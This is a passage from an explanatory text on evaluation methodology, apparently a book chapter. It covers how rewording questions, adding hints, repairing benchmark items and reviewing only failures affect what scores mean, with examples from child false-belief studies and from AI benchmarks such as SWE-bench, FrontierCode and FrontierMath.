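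A tester can often serve both purposes by marking each reply twice. Suppose 90 of 100 replies contain the right answer, and 72 of those are also in the form the prompt requested. The model scores 90% for knowledge and 72% for usable output, and the 18-point difference is due to bad formatting. If the tester rewords the prompt and the second score rises to 85% while the first stays at 90%, the new wording has improved the formatting without affecting the arithmetic.

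Double marking doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model that declines to write the list of moves leaves no list to mark for content. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the claim is about knowing the method or carrying it out, and ask for a program in the first case or a list of moves in the second.

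## Rewording a question the test-taker may have misunderstood

A model that can explain the Tower of Hanoi but can't list a thousand moves without a mistake shows a gap between competence and performance. Competence is the ability or understanding a tester wants to measure, while performance is what the test-taker does on the test, which also depends on memory, attention and understanding the question.

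Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that this gap can mislead testers in two ways. A model can have the ability but fail because of some other demand of the task, or it can find the right answer without using the ability.

A tester who suspects that a model was wrong for the wrong reasons will often reword the question. The reasoning goes like this:

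1. The test-taker gives a wrong answer.
2. The wrong answer may come from misreading the question.
3. A clearer wording removes the misreading.
4. The test-taker now answers correctly, so it had the ability all along.

The second step is a guess until the tester specifies the misreading and checks whether it would produce the test-taker's wrong answers. But the last step is the weakest, because the new wording may produce right answers for another reason, for example by making the correct option more attractive to someone who lacks the ability. Child psychologists have argued about this step, largely over a question about a marble, for decades.

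### The word "first"

In the false-belief task, a girl, Sally, puts her marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. Most four-year-olds choose the basket, while most three-year-olds choose the box, where the marble really is. Many psychologists concluded that three-year-olds don't understand that a belief can be false, and so lack part of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel.

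Bloom and German reply in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000) that a child can fail for many other reasons. The child has to follow two characters, remember both locations, and realise that the question is about where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, changes it, and asks what the photograph shows.

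Siegal and Beattie (1991) suggested that young children take the question to mean "Where will Sally have to look in order to find the marble?", as Westra (2016) explains in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*. The right answer to that question is the box, so the misreading predicts the mistake that three-year-olds make, which is good support for the second step.

Siegal and Beattie changed the question to ask where the character would look *first*. The share of their three-year-olds who got both stories right was 20% with the usual question and 60% with "first".

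Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006), in *Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures*, repeated the experiment in Iran with 90 three-year-olds and 104 four-year-olds. In one of their two stories, Maryam thinks her kitten is in the kitchen, but it is in the bathroom. Half the children heard the usual question and half heard the version with "first". The children averaged 0.68 out of 2 with the usual question and 1.32 with "first".

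| Age and question | Both stories right | One right | Neither right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, usual question | 4 | 5 | 36 | 0.29 |
| Three, "first" | 17 | 12 | 16 | 1.02 |
| Four, usual question | 22 | 9 | 20 | 1.04 |
| Four, "first" | 40 | 4 | 9 | 1.58 |

With one extra word in the question, the three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds who heard the usual question. But the stories told the children what Maryam thought, so the children only had to use her belief to predict what she would do. They didn't have to work out the belief themselves, as they would with Sally.

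### Checking for another route

The word "first" could also help children answer correctly without considering what Maryam believes. It suggests that she will have to look somewhere else afterwards, so the first place must be wrong, and a child could pick the place where the kitten isn't. Alternatively, the odd question might confuse three-year-olds into guessing, since their average of 1.02 is about what they would get by chance.

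To tell these explanations apart, the researchers needed stories in which the character's belief is true. For example, Maryam thinks the kitten is in the garage, and it is, so the right answer is the garage.

| What "first" does | Effect when the belief is false | Effect when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| Clears up a misreading | More right answers | Answers stay right |
| Pushes children towards the place where the pet isn't | More right answers | Answers become wrong |
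| Makes children guess | About half right | About half right |

Yazdi and colleagues gave both kinds of story to 22 three-year-olds, asking 13 of them the usual question and 9 the question with "first". When the belief was false, 2 of the 13 answered correctly, compared with 7 of the 9. When the belief was true, all 13 answered correctly, as did 7 of the 9. Most of the children who heard "first" were evidently not just naming the empty place.

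Nine children is a very small sample, and the researchers had already excluded another seven from that group for failing a question about the facts of the story. Siegal and Beattie had run a similar check with 12 children for each wording. In the two experiments together, adding "first" raised success on false beliefs from 7 of 25 children (28%) to 17 of 21 (81%). Success on true beliefs fell from 24 of 25 (96%) to 17 of 21 (81%). So "first" may have misled a few children, but a drop of 15 percentage points is much too small to explain a gain of 53.

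In a third experiment, Yazdi and colleagues used the true-belief story to screen 70 British children, and 18 of them failed. The other 52 saw a picture-book version of the Sally story and were asked both where Sally *thinks* the marble is and where she will look first. Of the 22 three-year-olds, three got both questions right and ten got only the "first" question right. Of the 30 four-year-olds, 17 got both right and five got only the "first" question right. No child got only the "think" question right. This is stronger evidence than the second experiment because the same children answered both questions, although the questions differ by more than the word "first".

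Researchers can also try the new wording on people who are thought to lack the ability. According to Westra, Surian and Leslie (1999) found that a similar rewording helped three-year-olds but not autistic participants, many of whom have difficulty with false beliefs. If "first" gave away the answer, it should have helped both groups. This check is another use of differential boost and has the same weakness, since the groups differ in many ways, including how they interpret conversation.

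### An objection from the combined studies

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) reached a different conclusion in their meta-analysis of false-belief studies. They accepted that memory, attention and wording affect performance, but found that no single change to the task removed the difficulty for the youngest children. Changes like adding "first" to the question seemed to help only older children, who might have been about to acquire the concept anyway. Wellman and colleagues also held that an improvement means little unless it takes children above chance.

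Yazdi and colleagues answered that the youngest children did benefit. In their first experiment, 20 of the 22 children aged 36 to 41 months who heard the usual question got both stories wrong, compared with 11 of the 25 who heard "first". The older children showed no sign of gaining more. Yazdi and colleagues also noted that the meta-analysis stopped at January 1998 and so missed several later studies of three-year-olds. This seems a good answer to the claim about age.

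They argued that 50%, the score expected from guessing, is the wrong standard because children who hear the usual question nearly always answer incorrectly rather than guess. A wording that gets half of them to answer correctly has therefore changed something.

That alone doesn't rule out guessing, but the individual results suggest that the children weren't all guessing. If the 45 three-year-olds who heard "first" had all guessed, about half would have got exactly one story right. Only 12 did, while 17 got both right and 16 got both wrong. The average of 1.02 probably combines two groups, one that could use Maryam's belief once the question was clear and one that still couldn't. Misreading the question can't fully explain the second group's errors, unless those children still misread it after hearing "first".

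The two sides also disagree about why "first" works. Yazdi and colleagues think it draws attention to the place the character has in mind, so the child needs less self-control to set aside where the pet really is. If so, the child may have understood the question from the start. If the tester only wants to know whether children can reason about false beliefs, self-control is also an access skill, so the rewording is a clarification under either explanation. The disagreement would matter more to someone who wants to predict how children behave when nobody draws their attention to the right place.

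### When the control can't tell the routes apart

Bloom and German think failing the false-belief task reveals little but passing it is informative. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts (2015), in *Don't Mention the Marble! The Role of Attentional Processes in False-Belief Tasks*, are more cautious about what passing shows. In their version, a toy girl called Lola puts her bananas in one of two cupboards, then turns her back while the experimenter moves them. The experimenter asks "Where will Lola go now?", without mentioning the bananas, and has the child act out the answer.

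Sixteen of 20 three-year-olds took Lola to the empty cupboard, an unusually high number for that age. In a control version, where Lola watched the bananas being moved, all 20 children took her to the full one. When the experimenter instead said that Lola was hungry and wanted a banana, then asked what she would do, only 1 of 20 passed.

The control shows that the children weren't simply choosing the empty cupboard. But they might have been associating Lola with the last place where she saw the bananas, without considering what she believed. That association would give the right answer in both versions, so the control can't rule it out. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts leave open whether the children relied on it or reasoned about Lola's belief.

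Hu and colleagues would say that how much it matters how a model reaches its answers depends on what "having" theory of mind means. If it means giving the answers people give, the association is good enough, at least for this task. If it means using the same kind of reasoning, the tester needs more items where the association and the belief lead to different answers.

### GPT-4 and the new curtains

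The same issue arose with language models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave several tests of social understanding to people and to three models that were current in 2023. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except the one about faux pas.

In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly identified such remarks as hurtful, but often answered the key question by stating that the story didn't make this clear. GPT-3.5 gave that answer even more often. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

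The researchers considered three explanations and reworded the question to tell them apart. They asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, rather than whether the speaker knew.

| Hypothesis | Why the model doesn't answer "no" | Expected reply to the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of inference | It can't work out what the speaker knew | No sign of the right explanation |
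| Buridan's ass, after the donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay | It finds the right explanation but can't rank it above others | Several explanations, presented as equally likely |
| Hyperconservatism | It ranks the right explanation first but won't commit to it | "More likely that they didn't know" |

GPT-4 answered the reworded question correctly every time. GPT-3.5 improved greatly but still missed the faux pas about 9% of the time. Strachan and colleagues concluded that the models had been too cautious to commit to an answer. They also rescored the original replies, giving credit whenever a model mentioned the right explanation as a possibility, but this barely changed the results, so the models usually gave the expected answer only after the question was reworded.

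Whether the new question is a clarification depends on what the test is meant to measure. GPT-4's first answer was strictly speaking reasonable, since the story doesn't specify what Lisa knew. If the test is meant to measure whether a model can infer what a speaker probably knew, the wording "more likely" removes a misunderstanding about how much certainty the tester expects. But people usually settle on the most likely explanation without being told to. If the test is also meant to measure that habit, the new question prompts a step the model was supposed to take unprompted. Strachan and colleagues take the result as evidence of competence without matching performance, because the models didn't use the inference to reach a conclusion on their own.

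### A perfect score that meant little

The researchers noticed a flaw in their experiment. The right answer was "didn't know" in every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. That might explain GPT-4's perfect score on the new question. It might also explain why LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, beat people on the original faux pas test and scored 100% in all but one run, although it was the weakest model overall.

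Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one, Michael, who was awkward and wrote poetry at school, meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the faux pas ending, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he won't come. In the neutral ending, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks whether Michael still writes poetry, which implies that she knows who he is and so reverses the right answer.

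GPT-4 chose "didn't know" more often after the faux pas, and "knew" more often after the question about poetry, than it did after the neutral ending. It was unsure in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral endings, compared with 6 of 90 after a faux pas. So asking which was more likely didn't force GPT-4 to choose between the two answers when the story gave it no reason to.

LLaMA2 chose "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral ending, but its answers to the neutral and third endings didn't differ significantly. Its responses also all stated that someone had said something they shouldn't have, even when Amanda had only asked for the bar. GPT-4 made that mistake in about 15% of responses to neutral endings, and people in 19%.

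The researchers call LLaMA2's superiority on the original test illusory, and the bar question makes that hard to dispute. The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence, because the 90 responses for each ending came from only six stories, each repeated 15 times. A larger set of stories might have revealed a small difference.

### Later attempts

The models in these studies have long since been replaced, and later research only partly covers newer ones. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4 scored 92% on a faux pas test when told to give the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes, compared with 60% in the earlier study. However, their data date from November 2023, and they say that GPT-5 still needs testing.

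The higher score fits the idea that GPT-4 had been too cautious, but the study isn't an exact replication. Holl-Etten and colleagues also used a longer version of the test with different questions, and they didn't mark answers down for expressing uncertainty. About 36% of GPT-4's answers in English still contained a word such as "maybe". The test includes ten control stories without a faux pas, but they report scores only for the stories that contain one. A model with LLaMA2's tendency to report offence even where there is none could have scored well on those.

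*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly, in newer models, how a prompt can raise scores in an unexpected way. Models played 150 rounds of a game as an employee who can work or shirk, against a program that decides whether to inspect. In one condition, the researchers had the model predict what the program would do before choosing. This should help a model that can anticipate an opponent but doesn't do so unprompted.

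| Model | Average payoff, usual prompt | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

All three models earned far more, but only GPT-4.1 could predict its opponent. Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, yet its payoff rose by more than half. Sohail and colleagues credit the prompt with improving the models' reasoning about the opponent. Their statistical analysis of the choices gives some support for this, but the prediction scores support it only for GPT-4.1. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so perhaps the prompt helped the other two models mainly by making them less repetitive and so harder to exploit. Without the accuracy figures, the higher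 payoffs would have looked like evidence that all three had learned to predict their opponent.

### Items that the new wording should not help

The studies of Sally and of faux pas both address the weak step by adding items on which real understanding and a shortcut lead to different answers. Usually these are items with the correct answer reversed, such as a story in which the character's belief is true or the speaker did know. The tester can also include items that were already clear, on which rewording the question should make no difference.

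In an invented example, a tester has 100 stories in which the speaker didn't know and 100 in which the speaker did. The tester tries two new wordings and measures how well each one separates the two kinds of story:

> separation = share of "didn't know" answers where that is right − share of "didn't know" answers where that is wrong

| Wording | "Didn't know" where right | "Didn't know" where wrong | Separation |
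|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| New wording A | 90% | 15% | 75 points |
| New wording B | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

Rewordings A and B look equally good on only the first 100 stories. But B just made the model more likely to answer "didn't know", and the model distinguishes the stories no better with B than with the original wording. A revealed an ability that the original wording hid, or at least one that the model wasn't using.

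The same check works for the bakers' problem. Suppose a tester thinks models get it wrong because they take 30 loaves to be each baker's output, and adds a general instruction to the template: "Treat quantities as totals for the whole group unless the problem says otherwise." The control is a version in which two bakers *each* make 30 loaves, so the right answer is 784. If a model then starts answering 364 on both the original, where it is correct, and the control, the instruction has biased it toward the smaller number.

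Reversed items must also be about as hard as the originals. Hu and colleagues describe a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Many models correctly said that Sam would expect chocolate, but wrongly gave the same answer after researchers made the bag transparent. The models may have used a shortcut, or they may have failed to connect transparency with what Sam can see, which the original story didn't require. Strachan and colleagues found that people failed half of a set of altered stories of this kind. A tester could first ask whether Sam can see the popcorn, and should also give the altered stories to people.

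Such a check question is safer to ask in a separate session. Rubio-Fernández and Geurts asked three-year-olds where the bananas were before asking what Lola would do next. Of the 20 who answered the check correctly and carried on with the story, 19 took Lola straight to the bananas.

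## Added information that gives away part of the answer

The question about where the bananas were probably drew the three-year-olds to the wrong cupboard, even though it gave them no new information. Extra words can also help a test-taker, sometimes too much. A hint is added content that lowers the demand on the target skill. If a tester uses the bakers' problem to measure planning, the sentence that names the method is a hint, and so is a less explicit reminder such as "Remember that some loaves go unsold."

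An added sentence can hint at the answer without mentioning it, by ruling out a wrong option or drawing attention to the one fact that matters. The same sentence may also clear up a real misreading, so a tester often can't tell just by reading it whether to count it as a hint or a clarification.

### A solver with the skill and a solver without it

One check is to give the original and reworded items to two solvers, one with the target skill and one without it. On a hypothetical test of 100 items with four options each, the unskilled solver can only guess, so it would get about 25% of the original items right.

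| Version | Skilled solver | Unskilled solver |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 25% |
| Clarified | 80% | 25% |
| Hinted | 85% | 45% |

The clarified version helps only the skilled solver, which suggests that the original wording kept it from using a skill it had. The hinted version raises the unskilled solver's score by 20 points. That gain can't come from a skill the solver doesn't have, so the added words must offer another way to reach the right answers, which the skilled solver can use too. A gain for the unskilled solver is therefore a sign of contamination. A tester who ran only the skilled solver would probably prefer the hinted version, because it produces the highest score.

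A hint could produce such a gain just by ruling out wrong options. If it eliminated two of the three wrong options on 80 of the 100 items, a guesser would on average get half of those 80 and a quarter of the other 20 right, or 45 in all.

The tester can also make a rough estimate of how much of the skilled solver's gain is a giveaway. Suppose the hint hands over the answer on a share g of the items and does nothing on the rest. For the unskilled solver:

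> g + (1 − g) × 0.25 = 0.45

This gives g ≈ 0.27. If the skilled solver had found those items about as hard as the others, the giveaway alone would raise its score to 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.60, or about 71%, but it scores 85%. The remaining 14 points may come from clearing up a misreading or from help that only a solver with some skill can use. These figures can't separate the two.

These solvers should have the same access skills and differ in the target skill, unlike the two groups in an accommodation experiment. If someone reads a decoding test aloud, the poor decoders are the unskilled solvers, and their large gain is evidence against reading the test aloud.

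Some gains by an unskilled solver are harmless. If the solver scored 15% on the original because the scorer threw out many of its guesses for bad formatting, a formatting instruction could raise its score to 25% without giving away any of the answer. A rise above 25% would need another explanation.

### When the unskilled solver gains nothing

If the unskilled solver doesn't gain, the addition may still be a hint. Someone who can't subtract or multiply won't solve the bakers' problem after reading which operations to use. With invented figures for three solvers:

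| Solver | Original | With the method named |
|---|---|---|
| Can't calculate or plan | 2% | 3% |
| Can calculate but can't plan | 15% | 85% |
| Can do both | 90% | 92% |

For the solver in between, the added sentence almost completely replaces the skill under test. A tester who compared only the weakest and strongest solvers would see gains of 1 and 2 points and conclude that the sentence was harmless.

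The most informative comparison uses a solver that lacks only the disputed skill. A weak model usually lacks several skills. To find a better solver, the tester can give models 30 − 4 and 26 × 14 as plain arithmetic, and keep those that get both right but fail the word problem.

Small leaks are also easy to miss. On 100 four-option items, a rise in accuracy from 25% to 30% could easily be due to chance. A rise of that size reaches two standard errors only with more than 600 items.

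### Bug reports that leave something out

Classifying an addition is harder when the original task was vague, because working out what someone wants may be part of the skill being tested. Programming tests are good examples. SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Tests that the model never sees then check whether the change works.

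The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the project's own solution, so they sometimes depend on details missing from the issue. In one example from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a user wants pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, to read the type labels in Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the user never mentioned. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails.

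OpenAI had tried to remove such items in 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how professional developers screened 1,699 problems for clear descriptions and suitable tests, with three developers reviewing each problem. The resulting benchmark kept 500. Filtering adds no words, so it can't add a hint, but it changes which problems the score is about. A high score on SWE-bench Verified supports a claim about fixing well-described problems but not about handling ordinary bug reports, since the reviewers discarded more than two-thirds of the problems.

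After the filtering, some tests still depended on missing information. In one problem, the model had to add an `edit_only` parameter to Django, a framework for building websites, although the issue didn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 solved this problem, and its written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI counts this among 31 nearly impossible problems that the model solved.

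Training-data contamination had given GPT-5.2 the parameter's name, which other models might lack. A vague item may therefore be less vague for some models than for others. If the tester puts the name in the issue, every model has it.

### What SWE-bench Pro added

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, added the missing details. It collected 1,865 problems from 41 projects and rewrote each issue as a problem statement. To stop the hidden tests from rejecting valid solutions, people then added a list of requirements and, where necessary, an interface naming the functions and classes that the tests expect.

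To see how much the additions mattered, they ran two models with and without them, limiting each run to 50 turns and $2.

| Model | Problem statement only | With requirements and interface |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.2% | 22.7% |

Both scores roughly tripled. Deng and colleagues say the scores were low without the additions because the tests accept only a narrow set of solutions. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. To check, someone would have to read the solutions that were rejected without the additions and count how many were valid.

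They also didn't run a weak model both with and without the additions. With all the additions and the same caps, Qwen3 32B solved 3.4% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 4.9%, so the additions can't have raised either score by more than that. The additions clearly don't let just any model pass, though they might still help a model that writes good code but is bad at deciding what to write.

To judge that, it helps to ask whether a capable programmer could have recovered the missing information from the issue and the code. If not, supplying it is a clarification. If so, supplying it may remove some of the work the tester wanted to see. One of the benchmark's published examples asks the model to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, an online catalogue. Four of its requirements fall at different points:

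| Requirement | Could a programmer work it out? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Call a new function `stage_from_google_books` | Not reliably | Clarification |
| Use Google Books only if two particular settings are on | Probably not | Clarification |
| Add new identifiers to a record without replacing the old ones | Probably, by considering what would be lost | Hint, if foresight is a target skill |
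| Update the import logic in a named file | Yes, by searching the code | Hint, if finding the right file is a target skill |

Deng and colleagues write that their requirements specify behaviour and never leak solutions. None of these four contains solution code, but the last one means the model doesn't have to search for the right file. Deng and colleagues include failure to find it among the categories they use to explain models' errors, so they presumably consider finding it part of the task.

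The paper states that, with the additions, the benchmark measures how well a model implements a change when given significant detail, not how well it resolves ambiguity. GPT-5's score of 25.9% with the additions is therefore evidence of how well it carries out a detailed specification. Its 8.4% without them still isn't a good measure of how well it handles vague requests, because a model could interpret a request sensibly and fail only because of a function name.

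Writing out requirements doesn't guarantee a sound item, either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. By July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### Keeping the request vague on purpose

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses incomplete prompts. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, chose them because it finds that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but still struggle to infer what a user wants. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task.

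Some of the criteria cover what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. A thorough programmer would find and fix both. A model could not infer the function name `get_annotation` from the issue, but it can find the second bug by reading the code. Adding "Fix the same bug in the other function" to the prompt would make the task fairer only if the tester didn't want to measure whether models look for the second bug themselves.

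| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

The new version separates these models much more clearly than the old one. The lower-scoring models may be especially bad at inferring what users leave out, but the new tasks also involve larger changes to the code and have 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to get any credit. Running the same tasks again with the unstated conditions written out would come much closer to isolating the effect of incomplete prompts.

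A high score on FrontierCode is evidence that a model would be useful to someone who writes informal requests. But a low score could mean either that the model misjudged what the user wanted or that it understood and wrote bad code.

A human programmer given an incomplete prompt would often ask for the missing information. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) describes a benchmark of 75 fully specified tasks, 25 of them from SWE-bench Pro, converted into conversations with a simulated user. The simulated user has the original task's requirements and goals and introduces the task to the model over several turns.

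Using a simulated user makes getting information part of the task, but it also makes hints harder to control. A model that gets a detail by asking a good question deserves credit for it. But the simulated user might also volunteer that detail because the model is going wrong, which would be a hint, and some models might get more of these hints than others. A tester would have to read the conversations to tell which happened.

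### Instructions around the question

Testers also add text to the prompt that applies to every item. Much of this text only explains how to take the test. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, lets models use Python while they work. The prompt, included in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), lists the available software packages and their versions, gives the 30-second limit on each calculation, and explains how to submit an answer. None of this helps a solver who doesn't know the mathematics. Without the package list, a model might lose points by relying on a package that wasn't installed.

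The prompt also states what type of answer each problem requires. This mainly specifies the format, but it can reveal a little about the solution. A model that gets 7/2 when the prompt calls for an integer can detect its mistake. It still has to find the right integer, so the help is probably slight on problems this hard. It could matter more on a problem with only a few plausible answers.

Information about how a task is scored can be more revealing. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of part of a software library for analysing networks. According to the prompt, hidden tests will time the code on random networks with 300 nodes and five connections per node, and it must be at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. It is fair to specify the required speed, but describing the test networks would allow a model to tune its code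 for exactly those networks. A pass is therefore good evidence that the code is fast on them, but weaker evidence that it is fast on networks in general. A separate test does check that the code gives correct results on other kinds of network.

Instructions can also prompt a habit without supplying any facts. Suppose a developer tests its model as an airline's customer-service agent and adds "Before each action, list the rules that apply to it." The model still has to find the rules and apply them, so the instruction is probably a clarification if the developer wants to know whether the model can follow the airline's policy. But it gives away part of the answer if the test is meant to measure whether the model consults the policy without a reminder.

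The unskilled solver test could easily miss the help that an instruction to list the rules gives, because a model that can't apply the rules gains nothing from listing them. The test should instead use a model that applies rules correctly when someone points them out but often fails to check for them. The score depends on both the model and the instruction, so an airline can interpret it only if the developer publishes the added text and, ideally, the score without it.

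### Repairing faulty items

The additions discussed so far were to items that work in some form. Other items are wrong, and their makers have good reason to change them. Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

Correcting a question can give a model a hint, unlike correcting the answer key, which leaves the question unchanged. When a mathematician adds a missing condition, it may make the problem solvable for the first time, but it may also suggest which theorem to use. With either kind of correction, a score on the new version describes performance on the 338 remaining problems and isn't comparable with a score on the old version, because a higher score may mean only that the key is now right.

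Removing badly written questions cannot add hints. Vendrow and colleagues did this to make what they call "platinum" benchmarks, which test whether models are reliable on simple tasks. A faulty question can make a model's real mistake look like a dispute over wording, so once such questions are removed, a failure is much better evidence that the model made a mistake. But the score no longer reflects how models handle ambiguous questions, which they will meet in use.

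Refining a benchmark can also change its balance of question types. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects and was made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. They later produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the original with HLE-Diamond in October. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% on the knowledge questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

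With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the two models' totals are 68% and 64%. If 80% of the questions had been about reasoning, the same accuracy on each kind would give totals of 74.0% and 72.4%, and the gap would shrink from 4 points to 1.6. The HLE-Diamond total can be used to compare models on this mixture of questions, but it can't be compared with a score on the original exam to measure progress, even if every change was an improvement.

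Score changes are also hard to interpret when testers repair items and replace easy ones at the same time. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, but also added new questions and removed ones that models had mastered. Models then scored 2 points lower on average. Repairs should usually raise scores and removing easy questions should lower them, so the small net change doesn't show that the repairs had little effect.

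Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of the 70 questions in CritPt, a physics benchmark. It dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. A model with that score that also solved the 30 dropped questions would score 84% on the full set. The shorter test distinguishes strong models better, but its scores understate how much of the full benchmark they can solve.

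### Reviewing only the failures

Reading every item is expensive, so reviewers often begin with the ones that models get wrong. This makes sense if they want to find faults quickly, but it biases the corrected score. Suppose a model scores 80 on 100 items, and some of the answers in the key are wrong:

| Model's original result | Items | Items with a wrong key | Change if the key is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
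| Failed | 20 | 8, where the model was right | +8 |
| Passed | 80 | 6, where the model made the same mistake as the key | −6 |

A tester who reviews only the failures will report 88%, while one who reviews everything will report 82%. Each correction in the failures-only review is justified, but all of them raise the score.

The bias can also put one model ahead of another. Suppose models A and B each pass 80 of 100 items, and 16 of the items are faulty. A fails eight of the faulty items and passes the other eight by luck, while B does the opposite. If the tester reviews only A's failures and removes the eight faulty items among them, 92 items remain. A's score is then 80 of 92, or 87%, and B's is 72 of 92, or 78%. Removing all 16 faulty items would leave both models at 86%.

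OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided in this way. It covered only the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, but the audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 problems are faulty. Tests that reject good solutions should be rarer among the problems that o3 solved consistently, but tests that accept bad solutions could be more common there.

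The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 of 500. If the leading model had failed all 82 flawed problems, dropping them would have raised its score to about 97%, even though no one had checked its successes. OpenAI instead concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful, and a large number of faults is enough to support that conclusion, wherever the reviewers found them. Epoch AI had also started from failures in an earlier review, reading 40 of the 85 problems in SWE-bench Verified that none of the top five systems could solve.

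The review by Vendrow and colleagues was less one-sided because it covered the failures of several models. Such a review misses a wrong answer key only if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. That is less likely than one model doing so, though models trained on similar text do share mistakes. Their main purpose was also to find real failures, which requires only a review of failures.

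Agreement between models can be a good way to find wrong keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. But comparing models with the key can't reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer, which may well happen on an old benchmark if models have memorised the key.

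A one-sided review can also lower scores. To repair Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI used models with web search to flag questions whose answers might be easy to look up, then had people check those questions and remove the ones with easily found answers. Such a review tends to lower the scores of models with web search because it removes questions they get right.

A tester who can't review every item can also review a random sample of the items the model passed. In the example with 80 passes, the tester might read 20 and find one or two wrong answer keys, which would suggest about four to eight among all 80. Even this rough estimate would be a reason not to report 88%.

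The bias can affect new wording as well as scores. A reviewer who has just read a model's wrong answer knows which fact the model overlooked, and the most natural fix is to mention it. If a model answers 420 to the bakers' problem because it ignored the unsold loaves, a reviewer might add "Remember that some loaves go unsold" and consider this a clarification. A reviewer who hadn't seen the answer would probably not have added that sentence, and might instead have noticed that "two bakers make 30 loaves" has two meanings.

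## Rewording tests that have no correct answer

A reviewer who repairs the bakers' problem can check the result against the correct answer, 364, but a personality questionnaire has no correct answers. Test-takers rate how far they agree with statements like "I worry about things", and any reply could be true of someone. Most tests of disposition, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than how well it can do something, also lack correct answers.

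Misunderstandings are hard to notice when a test has no answer key. A model that misreads the bakers' problem usually scores 0, which gives the tester a reason to look at the item. A model that answers "disagree" to "I worry about things" may be describing how it usually behaves, picking the second option out of habit, or reading the scale backwards, and the recorded answer is the same in each case.

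Clearer wording can also reveal which answer the tester would approve of. Telling a model that a question tests for racism makes that answer obvious, whereas telling it that the bakers' problem tests arithmetic doesn't help it reach 364. The comparison with an unskilled solver can't detect this problem, because such questions don't test a skill. Testers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another and whether they predict its behavior.

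### Introverted and extraverted at once

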